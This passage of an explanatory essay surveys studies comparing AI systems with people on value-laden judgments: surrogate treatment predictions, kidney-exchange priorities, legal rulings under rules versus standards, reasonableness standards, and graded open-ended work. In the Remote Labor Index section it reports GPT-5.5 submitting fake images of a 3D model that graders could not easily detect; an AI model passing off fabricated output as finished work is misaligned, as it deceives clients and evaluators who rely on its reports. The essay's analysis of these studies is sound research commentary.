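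*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but they tended to think that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had chosen what they thought was best for the patient, whatever the patient would have chosen. Greater accuracy would not persuade them, since they reject the principle of substituted judgment, which holds that a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen.

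People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a review which found that most patients' wishes about the end of life are stable, but that about 30 per cent of patients change theirs unpredictably. A healthy woman of 60 may say that she would rather die than depend on a wheelchair, and find at 70 that she enjoys her life in one. A model trained on her earlier answers could predict her old wish perfectly and still mislead her doctors about what she wants now.

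Relatives' knowledge and written instructions can be out of date too, so this is no reason to prefer them, but it does limit how accurate any predictor can be. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes language models that imitate particular people after receiving hundreds of their survey answers. In one test the models averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy on new questions. This was about 88 per cent of the score people achieved when they answered the same questions again, implying that people scored about 82 per cent. If treatment wishes are equally changeable, a predictor that is right 80 per cent of the time may already be close to the highest accuracy possible.

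### Learning a public's priorities for kidneys

Substituted judgment uses one patient's wishes as the standard, but when a decision affects a whole public, people's wishes conflict and researchers have to combine them. The best-studied example is kidney exchange. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient in the same position, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie for the highest number, so the algorithm also needs a way to choose which patients benefit.

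Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to learn the tie-breaker from the public. They first asked 100 people online which facts about patients a policy "morally ought" to consider and which it ought not to. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers then invented eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Another 289 people chose between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

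To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient *i* a score *p_i* such that:

**chance that people choose *i* over *j* = *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*).**

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank received a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer received 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the healthy patient 1/1.236, or about 81 per cent, of the time. The scores reflect how often people prefer one patient, not how strongly, so these scores don't mean that people think saving the healthy patient is four times as important. If everyone preferred her only slightly, her score would be far higher.

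Freedman and colleagues were aware of this and used the scores only to break ties, so the algorithm never gave up a transplant to help a favoured patient. In simulations of a five-year period, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the weights. But with the weights, the most favoured kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. The difference mainly affected patients whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made almost no difference. Dawes had similarly found that crude weights often predict well enough. The researchers presented the work as a demonstration and did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

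### Whether people give the same answer twice

Learning weights from a survey makes sense only if people would give similar answers on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by questioning the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session included 60 choices between two kidney patients. Six of these choices appeared in every session, with the details rearranged to make them harder to recognise.

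The larger of the two experiments produced usable data from 52 people. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time when one patient had a clear advantage, but 86 to 88 per cent of the time in the three cases that divided them. Only five never changed an answer.

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. They changed their minds more often when the weights fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. Some of these choices may have been near-ties, and in others neither patient may have been better, as with the town's library and road.

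Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. On average, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on about 73 per cent. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting models to so few answers, since models of an imaginary person who always followed one rule agreed only 89 per cent of the time. The remaining disagreement suggests that a single survey can misrepresent what someone thinks.

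If a person has a settled view that passing moods obscure, averaging her answers over several sessions would help in the same way as building a model of a judge. But if she is torn between two patients, the average only shows how often she leaned each way. A program that always chose her more frequent answer would imply a firmer preference than she has.

### Language models that choose between patients

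Language models could make such surveys unnecessary if they already weighed patients as people do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on choices that earlier studies had put to people. Newer models may behave differently. The Penn State-led team presented the results in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

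One set of 14 choices involved patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and each model answered it 60 times. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly matched the human majority, choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched it less reliably when only the number of dependants differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured patients with fewer dependants, whereas most people favoured those with more.

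The models differed more from people when they had to trade one consideration against another. In Freedman's 28 pairs, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of the patients' other traits. People were more flexible, and might choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had also had cancer. In the cases that had divided Boerstler's participants, the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity.

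The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across the 14 choices, 17.3 per cent of people's answers were minority answers, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of the models'. This is partly because the human answers came from many people who disagreed, while each model was a single program answering repeatedly. One person with firm views might answer almost as uniformly. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would consult one program repeatedly, so its answers should reflect the spread of opinion.

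If 83 per cent of the public would give the kidney to one patient, a program that chose the other patient in 17 per cent of such cases would not clearly serve the public better than one that always followed the majority. The more serious worry is that a doctor who sees only the program's choice won't know that many people would have chosen differently. Reporting the split could address this.

Letting each respondent refuse to choose is a better test of indecision. When Dickerson and colleagues offered the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the cases and the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still far less than people. Rewording the option, for instance as "I need more information", changed little. Hesitation doesn't necessarily show special insight into a case, though, since someone may only want to avoid blame. Fetzer (2026),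 in *Who gets the kidney?*, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may hesitate because "they don't want to accept agency".

The researchers took 40 choices from each of 132 people, fine-tuned four smaller language models on the first 30, and tested them on the last ten. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy in predicting people's choices from between 54 and 58 per cent to between 69 and 77 per cent. A decision tree, which is a series of simple questions about the two patients, reached 78 per cent with the same data, so the language models' general knowledge gave them no advantage.

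The fine-tuned models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. They missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped a coin. Some of these misses may be unavoidable, because a person may hesitate over a case one day and not the next.

### Acting on an accurate prediction

If a future model could predict exactly how the public would answer any question about allocating kidneys, it would be useful to the committees that set priorities for real exchanges. According to Freedman and colleagues, these committees often set priorities in an opaque and improvised way. A committee could use the model to check whether it had misjudged what patients and donors want.

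The model's accuracy would not show that the public was right. In Freedman's first survey, nine people thought a criminal record should count and four thought it should not. If most of the public wanted former prisoners to be last in the queue, an accurate model would predict that, but one could still object that a kidney is not a reward for good behaviour. Most respondents thought it unacceptable to consider race, but a model trained on the choices of a more prejudiced public would learn that prejudice too. Researchers can remove such factors before training, but someone must first decide which ones to remove.

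People's choices can also be based on wrong forecasts. Freedman and colleagues say that whoever sets the priorities should have expert advice, for example about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. If respondents wrongly believed such a patient had a year to live, they would rank her too low, and a perfect model of their choices would reproduce the mistake. In that case, a better medical forecast would improve the decision more than a better model of the public.

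A patient's wishes about her own treatment carry more weight than a stranger's opinion about who should get a kidney, however accurately a model predicts that opinion. Adults may refuse treatment for reasons their doctors think foolish, so a correct prediction that the woman in the coma would refuse resuscitation largely settles what her doctors should do.

Neither kind of prediction gives anyone the right to act on it. American states have their own laws on who may decide for an incapacitated patient, and Shalowitz and colleagues accept that those laws might have to change before a hospital could use a predictor instead of a relative.

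## Experiments comparing AI with human judges on legal standards

Legal scholars have compared language models with professional judges, whereas the kidney studies compared them with members of the public. The scholars usually give a model a case that judges have already decided in an experiment. These experiments come closest to testing AI directly against the people who make value-laden decisions for a living.

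Interpreting the results requires distinguishing formalist from equitable judges. A formalist judge applies the legal rule to the facts and accepts the result, even if it seems harsh. An equitable judge treats the rule as a strong reason but will depart from it when following it would be unjust. For example, a tenant who has 30 days to appeal against an eviction might spend the last week of that period in hospital and file on day 31. The formalist rejects the appeal, while the equitable judge may hear it, even though both may know the law equally well.

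### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, with invented briefs that focused on one easily understood point of law. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with a precedent, and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic. Each judge saw only one of the four resulting versions. If precedent matters, judges should uphold the lower court's decision more often when it agrees with the precedent, whatever the defendant is like.

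According to MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017), the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the legally irrelevant characteristics that the researchers chose for the defendant had a large one.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Law students in the same experiment had also followed precedent and ignored sympathy.

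Posner and Saran then tried to prompt GPT-4o into deciding more like the judges. They reported little success in their January 2025 draft and none in the revised version. The model's formalism was therefore not due only to the wording of their original instructions.

The results for the human judges are less certain. With 31 judges divided among four versions, each version had about eight, so a few different decisions could have changed the result. The precedent was also deliberately weak, so judges who gave it little weight may have been reading the law correctly. If so, GPT-4o's strong response to it would not show that the model was the better lawyer.

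### A car accident in the wrong state

A later experiment used a more ordinary dispute. When a court hears a case about an accident in another state, it must first decide which state's law applies. Some states use a rule, such as always applying the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a standard, such as the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

In *Law Matters* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictional case of this kind. The court sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota, which determined whether a rule or a standard applied. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the accident and the parties' shared home were in Kansas or Nebraska, and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

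Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 followed the law every time under both the rule and the standard, while the judges followed it 52 per cent of the time. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The judges may not have been guessing, even though their score of 52 per cent is close to chance. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. If the law required a cap in half of the cases, a judge who always awarded full compensation would follow it exactly half the time. She might have misread the law, or thought it wrong to leave an injured person with part of the bill because of a state border.

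The larger experiment did not find the sympathy effect seen in the smaller one. Its results suggest instead that judges departed from the law because they preferred full compensation. That preference is easier to defend than a preference for likeable defendants, because it concerns what the injured person is owed. But the judges' task was not to choose the best rule on damages. When a state has adopted a rule to settle which law applies, it is hard to see ignoring that rule as part of a judge's job.

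### Balancing law and fairness

Both experiments told the participants to decide a case under the law, so a model that ignored fairness may only have been following instructions. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by changing the instructions. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions in total, they compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided short invented cases with how laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, decided them.

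When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in their decisions and reasons. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules, whereas people balanced the two. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do instead of deciding for themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

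In the late eviction appeal, a judge who balances the deadline against fairness might excuse a tenant who was one day late because of a hospital stay and reject one who was three months late with no excuse. A program based only on the deadline would reject both, and one based only on hardship might accept both if both would lose their homes. In either program, the person who writes the instruction makes the value judgment for every case at once, by giving fairness either no weight or all of it.

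Newer models may do better. *JusticeAxis*, a benchmark published by Tu, Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, covers 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote out three judgments: the court's own, one that applies the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that relies on grounds with no legal basis. For a parent who stole food, these might be a suspended sentence, the usual prison term and an acquittal because hunger excuses theft. The researchers recorded which of the three was closest to each model's outcome, based on the type of penalty and the length of the sentence. They did not assess the quality of the model's argument. The table gives their results for 128 cases.

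| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

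The top four are commercial models, and their errors were usually towards rigidity. The other three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they more often relied on unsupported grounds. The commercial models made so few errors that the direction of those errors is uncertain. GPT-5.6 got eight cases wrong, seven of them towards rigidity, while Gemini 3.8 Flash got twelve wrong, split seven to five.

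Tu and colleagues also built a system around Qwen3.8-27B that gave it, among other things, lessons about how courts had treated comparable circumstances. The system raised the model's agreement with the courts from 54.7 to 85.2 per cent. Without those lessons, its errors shifted back towards the statute's default outcome. Rigidity may therefore come partly from a lack of information about how courts exercise discretion, which would explain why rewording the prompt had so little effect on GPT-4o.

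But *JusticeAxis* tests a different kind of flexibility, so it does not overturn the earlier findings. A criminal court usually has lawful discretion over the sentence, so a judge can be lenient without breaking a rule. The judges in the car-accident case had no discretion to ignore a cap on damages. A model could learn to use lawful discretion and still never depart from a rule that allows none.

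The benchmark also treats the court's decision as correct, so a model would score well by copying a harsh court's severity and lose points for showing justified mercy. Some of the agreement may also come from memorised cases. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the recorded sentence in 85 per cent of cases, although similar charges can lead to very different sentences. The researchers changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes, but recordings of these cases were public, and a model might recognise a case from its facts.

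### What 26 models consider reasonable

Much of the law requires people to behave "reasonably" without defining what that means. A shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, but no statute sets the number of minutes. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about such standards to 500 people and 26 models. Each question called for a number, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked about half of the people for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They asked the models only for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question. The models included Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and Grok 3.

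Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers generally tracked people's, which is notable because nobody can look up the standard. On most questions the typical answers were fairly close, even though the researchers gave no context and told the models not to reason first.

The models' answers varied much less than people's, however. The difference was statistically significant for 20 of the 25 questions. Almost every model's answer to how much notice a landlord should give was 24 hours. Half of the models' answers about the price of a demonstration permit were $50 or very close to it, while people's answers typically differed from the human median by $75. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. On some questions, such as how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, the models' answers varied more than people's.

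The typical answers also differed in ways that often favoured governments and companies:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
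| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues say that the models' typical answer did not diverge wildly from people's on any question, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 10 days and 90. They also describe the tilt as a preliminary finding because they had not designed the questions to detect it.

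Knowledge of the law could explain some of the tilt. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for deporting people after a final removal order, so the models may have repeated the statutory figure, while the public gave its own opinion. Likewise, several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. A model that reports the legal figure does not necessarily favor the government, but it is treating whatever the law already allows as reasonable instead of judging what is reasonable.

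The models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other groups. The people's own answers differed clearly by group on only three questions.

Whether the narrow spread is a fault depends on what a reasonableness standard is for. The variation among people is mostly noise if the standard exists to find one proper amount of notice, and the models have removed that noise. But if the standard is meant to let juries bring the views of different communities into the law, the models have removed variation that it was supposed to include. The 500 people's answers can't settle this. Respondents finished the whole survey in under seven minutes on average, so some of the variation must reflect hasty guesses, but some may reflect real disagreement about how much power a landlord should have.

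### How to score a departure from the rule

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more accurately than human judges made GPT-4o a better judge or a worse one. According to a Washington Post column reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result reveals either the human judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom.

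The data can't show whether the AI or the judge decides better, because that depends on whether departing from the rule is an error. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the rule requires a sympathetic party to lose. The AI follows the rule in all 100, while a judge departs from it in 30. If every departure is an error, the judge makes 30 errors and the AI makes none.

If judges should sometimes depart from the rule, and justice requires it in 20 of the 100 cases, the AI has decided all 20 wrongly. The judge's error count depends on where she made her 30 departures. If they include 18 of the 20 cases, she has made 12 unjustified departures and missed two justified ones, for 14 errors. If they include only ten, she has made 20 unjustified departures and missed ten justified ones, for 30 errors.

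| How we score departures | AI's errors | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every departure is an error | 0 | 30 |
| 20 cases call for one, and the judge finds 18 | 20 | 14 |
| 20 cases call for one, and the judge finds 10 | 20 | 30 |

The judge is equally lenient in all three rows, and an experiment would record the same 30 departures. If all errors count equally, she does better than the AI only when more than half of her departures are justified. Accepting that judges may depart from rules therefore doesn't show that the human judges did better, because they must also depart in the right cases.

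Meehl asked for the same kind of count when clinicians said they could spot exceptions, but he could check their predictions against recorded outcomes. No record shows which 20 legal cases deserved an exception. A panel could list them, but its members would have to decide how much fairness matters compared with the rule, which is what the AI and the judge disagree about.

Posner and Saran lean towards thinking the judges decided better than GPT-4o. They argue, in a passage quoted by the American bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, that the judges' apparent weakness is really a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result. They also argue that, since GPT-4o decided much as the students did, we have to conclude that it judged worse than the professionals unless we think students judge better than professionals.

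The argument from the students is weaker than it looks. Professional judges are surely better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness, but that doesn't mean they are better at everything. Experience may teach a judge when to make an exception to a rule, but it may also make her confident enough to ignore a rule she dislikes. If we assume that professionals are right because they are professionals, no experiment could show that they were wrong.

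The war-crimes case is also a questionable example of wise discretion. An equitable judge departs from a rule because of a fact that affects what is fair, such as the tenant's stay in hospital. A defendant's attractive personality has little bearing on whether he committed a war crime. Someone who thinks judges should sometimes bend rules could therefore still count this departure against them.

Posner returned to the subject in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He suggested that models are formalists because they learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which may conceal what moved the judge. This is plausible, but it supports the models' critics only if the hidden motives are good. If judges leave their sympathies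 out of their opinions because they would be embarrassed to defend them, a model that learned only from the official story might have learned the better reasons for deciding a case.

He also doubted that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. The same doubt applies to human judges, as his own account of the official story implies. He stressed that courts belong to a complicated structure of institutions that would be hard to reproduce. In a case that could go either way, he would still want a person to decide, however well the model judges.

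### Values in reading the law

Scoring the AI as correct also assumes that everyone can tell what the law requires. That was easy enough in the experiments with fixed rules, but often it isn't. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) criticises judges and scholars who want to use language models to discover the ordinary meaning of legal words. In a 2024 case, for example, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked models whether "landscaping" includes installing an in-ground trampoline.

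A standard example is a sign that says "No vehicles in the park". A pram fits one dictionary definition of a vehicle because it carries someone, but most people would not call it one here, particularly if they think the sign exists to prevent accidents. Anyone applying the sign must decide whether its purpose should count. Pruss and Allen argue that choosing the relevant context is a value judgment, and that measuring how people use words, whether with a survey or a model, cannot settle it.

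They illustrate this with a 2020 Supreme Court decision about a 1964 law against sex discrimination at work. Justices who all claimed to follow the text's ordinary meaning disagreed about whether the law protected gay and transgender employees. The majority reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men is treating him differently because of his sex. One dissenting justice replied that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood the words that way. Better data about attitudes in 1964 would not have settled the dispute, because the justices disagreed about whether those attitudes were relevant to the law's meaning.

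Pruss and Allen accept that judges might become more consistent if they all used the same model with the same prompt. But they argue that this would only shift the value judgments to the engineers who built the model and the people who wrote its training text, and make those judgments harder to see. Coan and Surden (2024) similarly argue in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* that language models can't eliminate the need for human judgment in constitutional law.

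When a legislature replaces a standard with a speed limit, it takes a value judgment away from individual police officers. That isn't necessarily a loss, because the legislature decides in public, where voters can object. With a model, though, nobody may have made the judgment deliberately. If 26 models rate 90 days of detention as acceptable where the public would accept ten, there is no record of a debate about the figure.

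Although Pruss and Allen were not writing about the experiments with judges, their argument applies most to those in which a court must apply a standard. In these, whoever designed the experiment may have made a value judgment in deciding which answer counts as following the law. The argument has little force when a rule determines which state's law applies.

### The case for the consistent judge

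There are still good reasons to prefer the formalist. A lawmaker who chooses a rule over a standard usually wants to limit discretion, and a judge who makes exceptions replaces that choice with her own. People can plan their lives around a rule that courts apply predictably. Judges may also show mercy to the wrong people, as the racial gap in Virginia's sentences suggests. Strict application can even help improve the law, because lawmakers are more likely to fix a rule when they can see all the harm it does than when judges quietly make exceptions. But the tenant who was in hospital will still lose her home before anyone amends the deadline.

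Consistency also has some experimental support. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers compared models with 123 retired judges on criminal sentences. They didn't know the correct sentences, so they used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark. Every model was closer to that average than the typical judge was. The researchers argue that the models would therefore be closer to any plausible correct sentence, and conclude that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

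That conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose judges give an average of five years for a crime, with a standard deviation of two years, and a model always gives four. The model is closer to the average than the judges typically are. If the right sentence is five years, the judges' mean squared error is 4 and the model's is 1. But if the right sentence is seven years, the judges' error is 2² + 2², or 8, and the model's is 3², or 9. The model is more accurate only if the right sentence is below six and a half years. Matching the judges' average exactly would guarantee an improvement, but being close to it does not.

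A more basic doubt is whether the models are consistent in difficult cases. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers then tested 20 AI judges, including three of those models and versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, some with different amounts of reasoning. Each AI judge read the facts and one argument from each side, then chose a winner.

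The advocates argued for randomly chosen sides, so each would win about half the time if the quality of their arguments made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

Arguments should have some influence on the result, since a hearing would otherwise have little point. Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge should be open to persuasion but should not simply favour the more skilful advocate. To try to find out which was happening, they gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. Those advocates won more often in all eight comparisons, which suggests that legal content matters, but the gains were small. Nobody can say how often the better argument ought to win in cases that divided real judges.

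Changing the order of the arguments is a cleaner test, because neither a formalist nor an equitable judge has a reason to care which side she reads first. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order, the winner changed in 11 per cent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, and in 58 per cent with GPT-5 nano on minimal reasoning, the least consistent.

Part of this is random variation. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its more common answer 92 per cent of the time, so two runs could differ by chance in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15 per cent, of cases. Reversing the order changed only 11 per cent of its decisions, which doesn't establish an effect of order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer 97 per cent of the time, so chance could explain changes in at most about 6 per cent of cases, but reversing the order changed 18 per cent of its decisions. Whether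 the cause is chance or order, a party could win or lose for a reason unrelated to the law or fairness.

Suttle and Lillis did not have human judges decide the same cases, so the models may still be more consistent than people, who also hear one side first. But a model's perfect record in the car-accident case does not show that it would be equally consistent in appeals where the law leaves room for disagreement, which is where a judge's values matter most.

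## Open-ended work and moral advice graded by people

The experiments on AI judges usually treated a legal rule or a court's own decision as the correct answer. AI now also does a lot of work that has no correct answer, such as designing a logo, choosing a research project or advising someone whether to forgive a brother. Researchers evaluate this work by asking people to grade it. A high grade may mean that the work did what a client wanted, that experts approved of it, or only that the people who read it liked it.

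### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects from freelancers, including animations, floor plans and data dashboards. Most were real paid work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers kept each project's brief, accompanying files and finished work by the professional. An AI agent, a program that can carry out a long task on a computer by itself, receives the brief and the files and has to do the whole job.

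Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. The agent's work passes if it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, so the graders judge the work as a whole.

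This matters for decisions that people keep for themselves because nobody has defined the goal. No one can list everything that makes a logo good, just as admissions officers can't list everything they want in a student. If agents can produce good logos anyway, the lack of a written goal is a weaker reason to keep such work for people.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

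The rise came from the test setup as well as from better models. In the July tests, a second program inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. The scores therefore measure a model together with its tools and spending, though an employer would be paying for all of these too.

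The graders agreed 94.4 per cent of the time in the original study, but this is weak evidence that they were reliable, because almost all of the work they saw was bad. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5 per cent of projects would agree about 95 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). At a pass rate of 41.3 per cent, random graders would agree only about 52 per cent of the time, so high agreement on recent work would be much stronger evidence of reliability. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

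AI graders did much worse in July, when they overestimated GPT-5.5's pass rate almost threefold, 新智元 reports. For one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, and a grader could detect the fakes only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

The index leaves out tutoring, teamwork and other jobs that involve dealing with people. It also treats a single client's wishes as the standard for good work. Suppose a town commissions a war memorial and the brief specifies a bronze soldier, but half the town wanted a plain wall of names. An agent's design could easily pass, because a grader who starts from the brief doesn't have to consider the dispute over what it should have specified.

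### Choosing which experiment to run

Researchers often have to decide what is worth trying, an ability they call research taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this ability by measuring how well models design experiments and interpret the results. They gave 20 models eight problems in AI research, on topics such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. A separate coding program ran the experiments each model or expert proposed, so that programming skill would not affect the result.

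Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model was twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months.

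This is good evidence against the idea that anything we call taste or judgment must be left to people. However, choosing an experiment meant predicting a score that the researchers later measured. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves and deliberately made the results quick and easy to check. *TasteVal* is therefore more like the studies of prediction than it first appears. A foundation deciding whether to fund research on malaria or dementia has to predict which research will succeed, but it also has to decide how much each disease matters.

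Models have done less well at judging research when they were graded against experts' opinions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

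In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them before anyone ran them. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. But the experiments the models ranked highest were not clearly better than the ones they had written down first, so there was little evidence that the models could identify their best ideas.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has found a similar difference. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that public models succeeded half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The length of task they could complete at that rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models were also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

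One of the hard-to-score tasks was to design a new test for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Meeting the bar presumably didn't require a design to be useful to METR, but the models had still improved a good deal.

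### Research papers that experts rejected

A project called CRUX gave agents more freedom. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams that had written papers on AI but not yet published them, so an agent could not look up their findings. The researchers gave an agent each paper's main question, six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. Each team then reviewed the agent's paper as it would a conference submission. The team had spent months on the same question, so it could judge the agent's answer in detail.

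The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the programming without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

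The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Expert reviewers are also inconsistent. Two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, disagreed on about a quarter of decisions when they assessed the same papers. These doubts matter less because the agents' papers were not close to acceptance. The reviewers said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, which is a serious fault whatever one's values. They also said the findings were of limited interest, but that judgment depends more on what a reviewer considers important.

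### Whether the gap is growing

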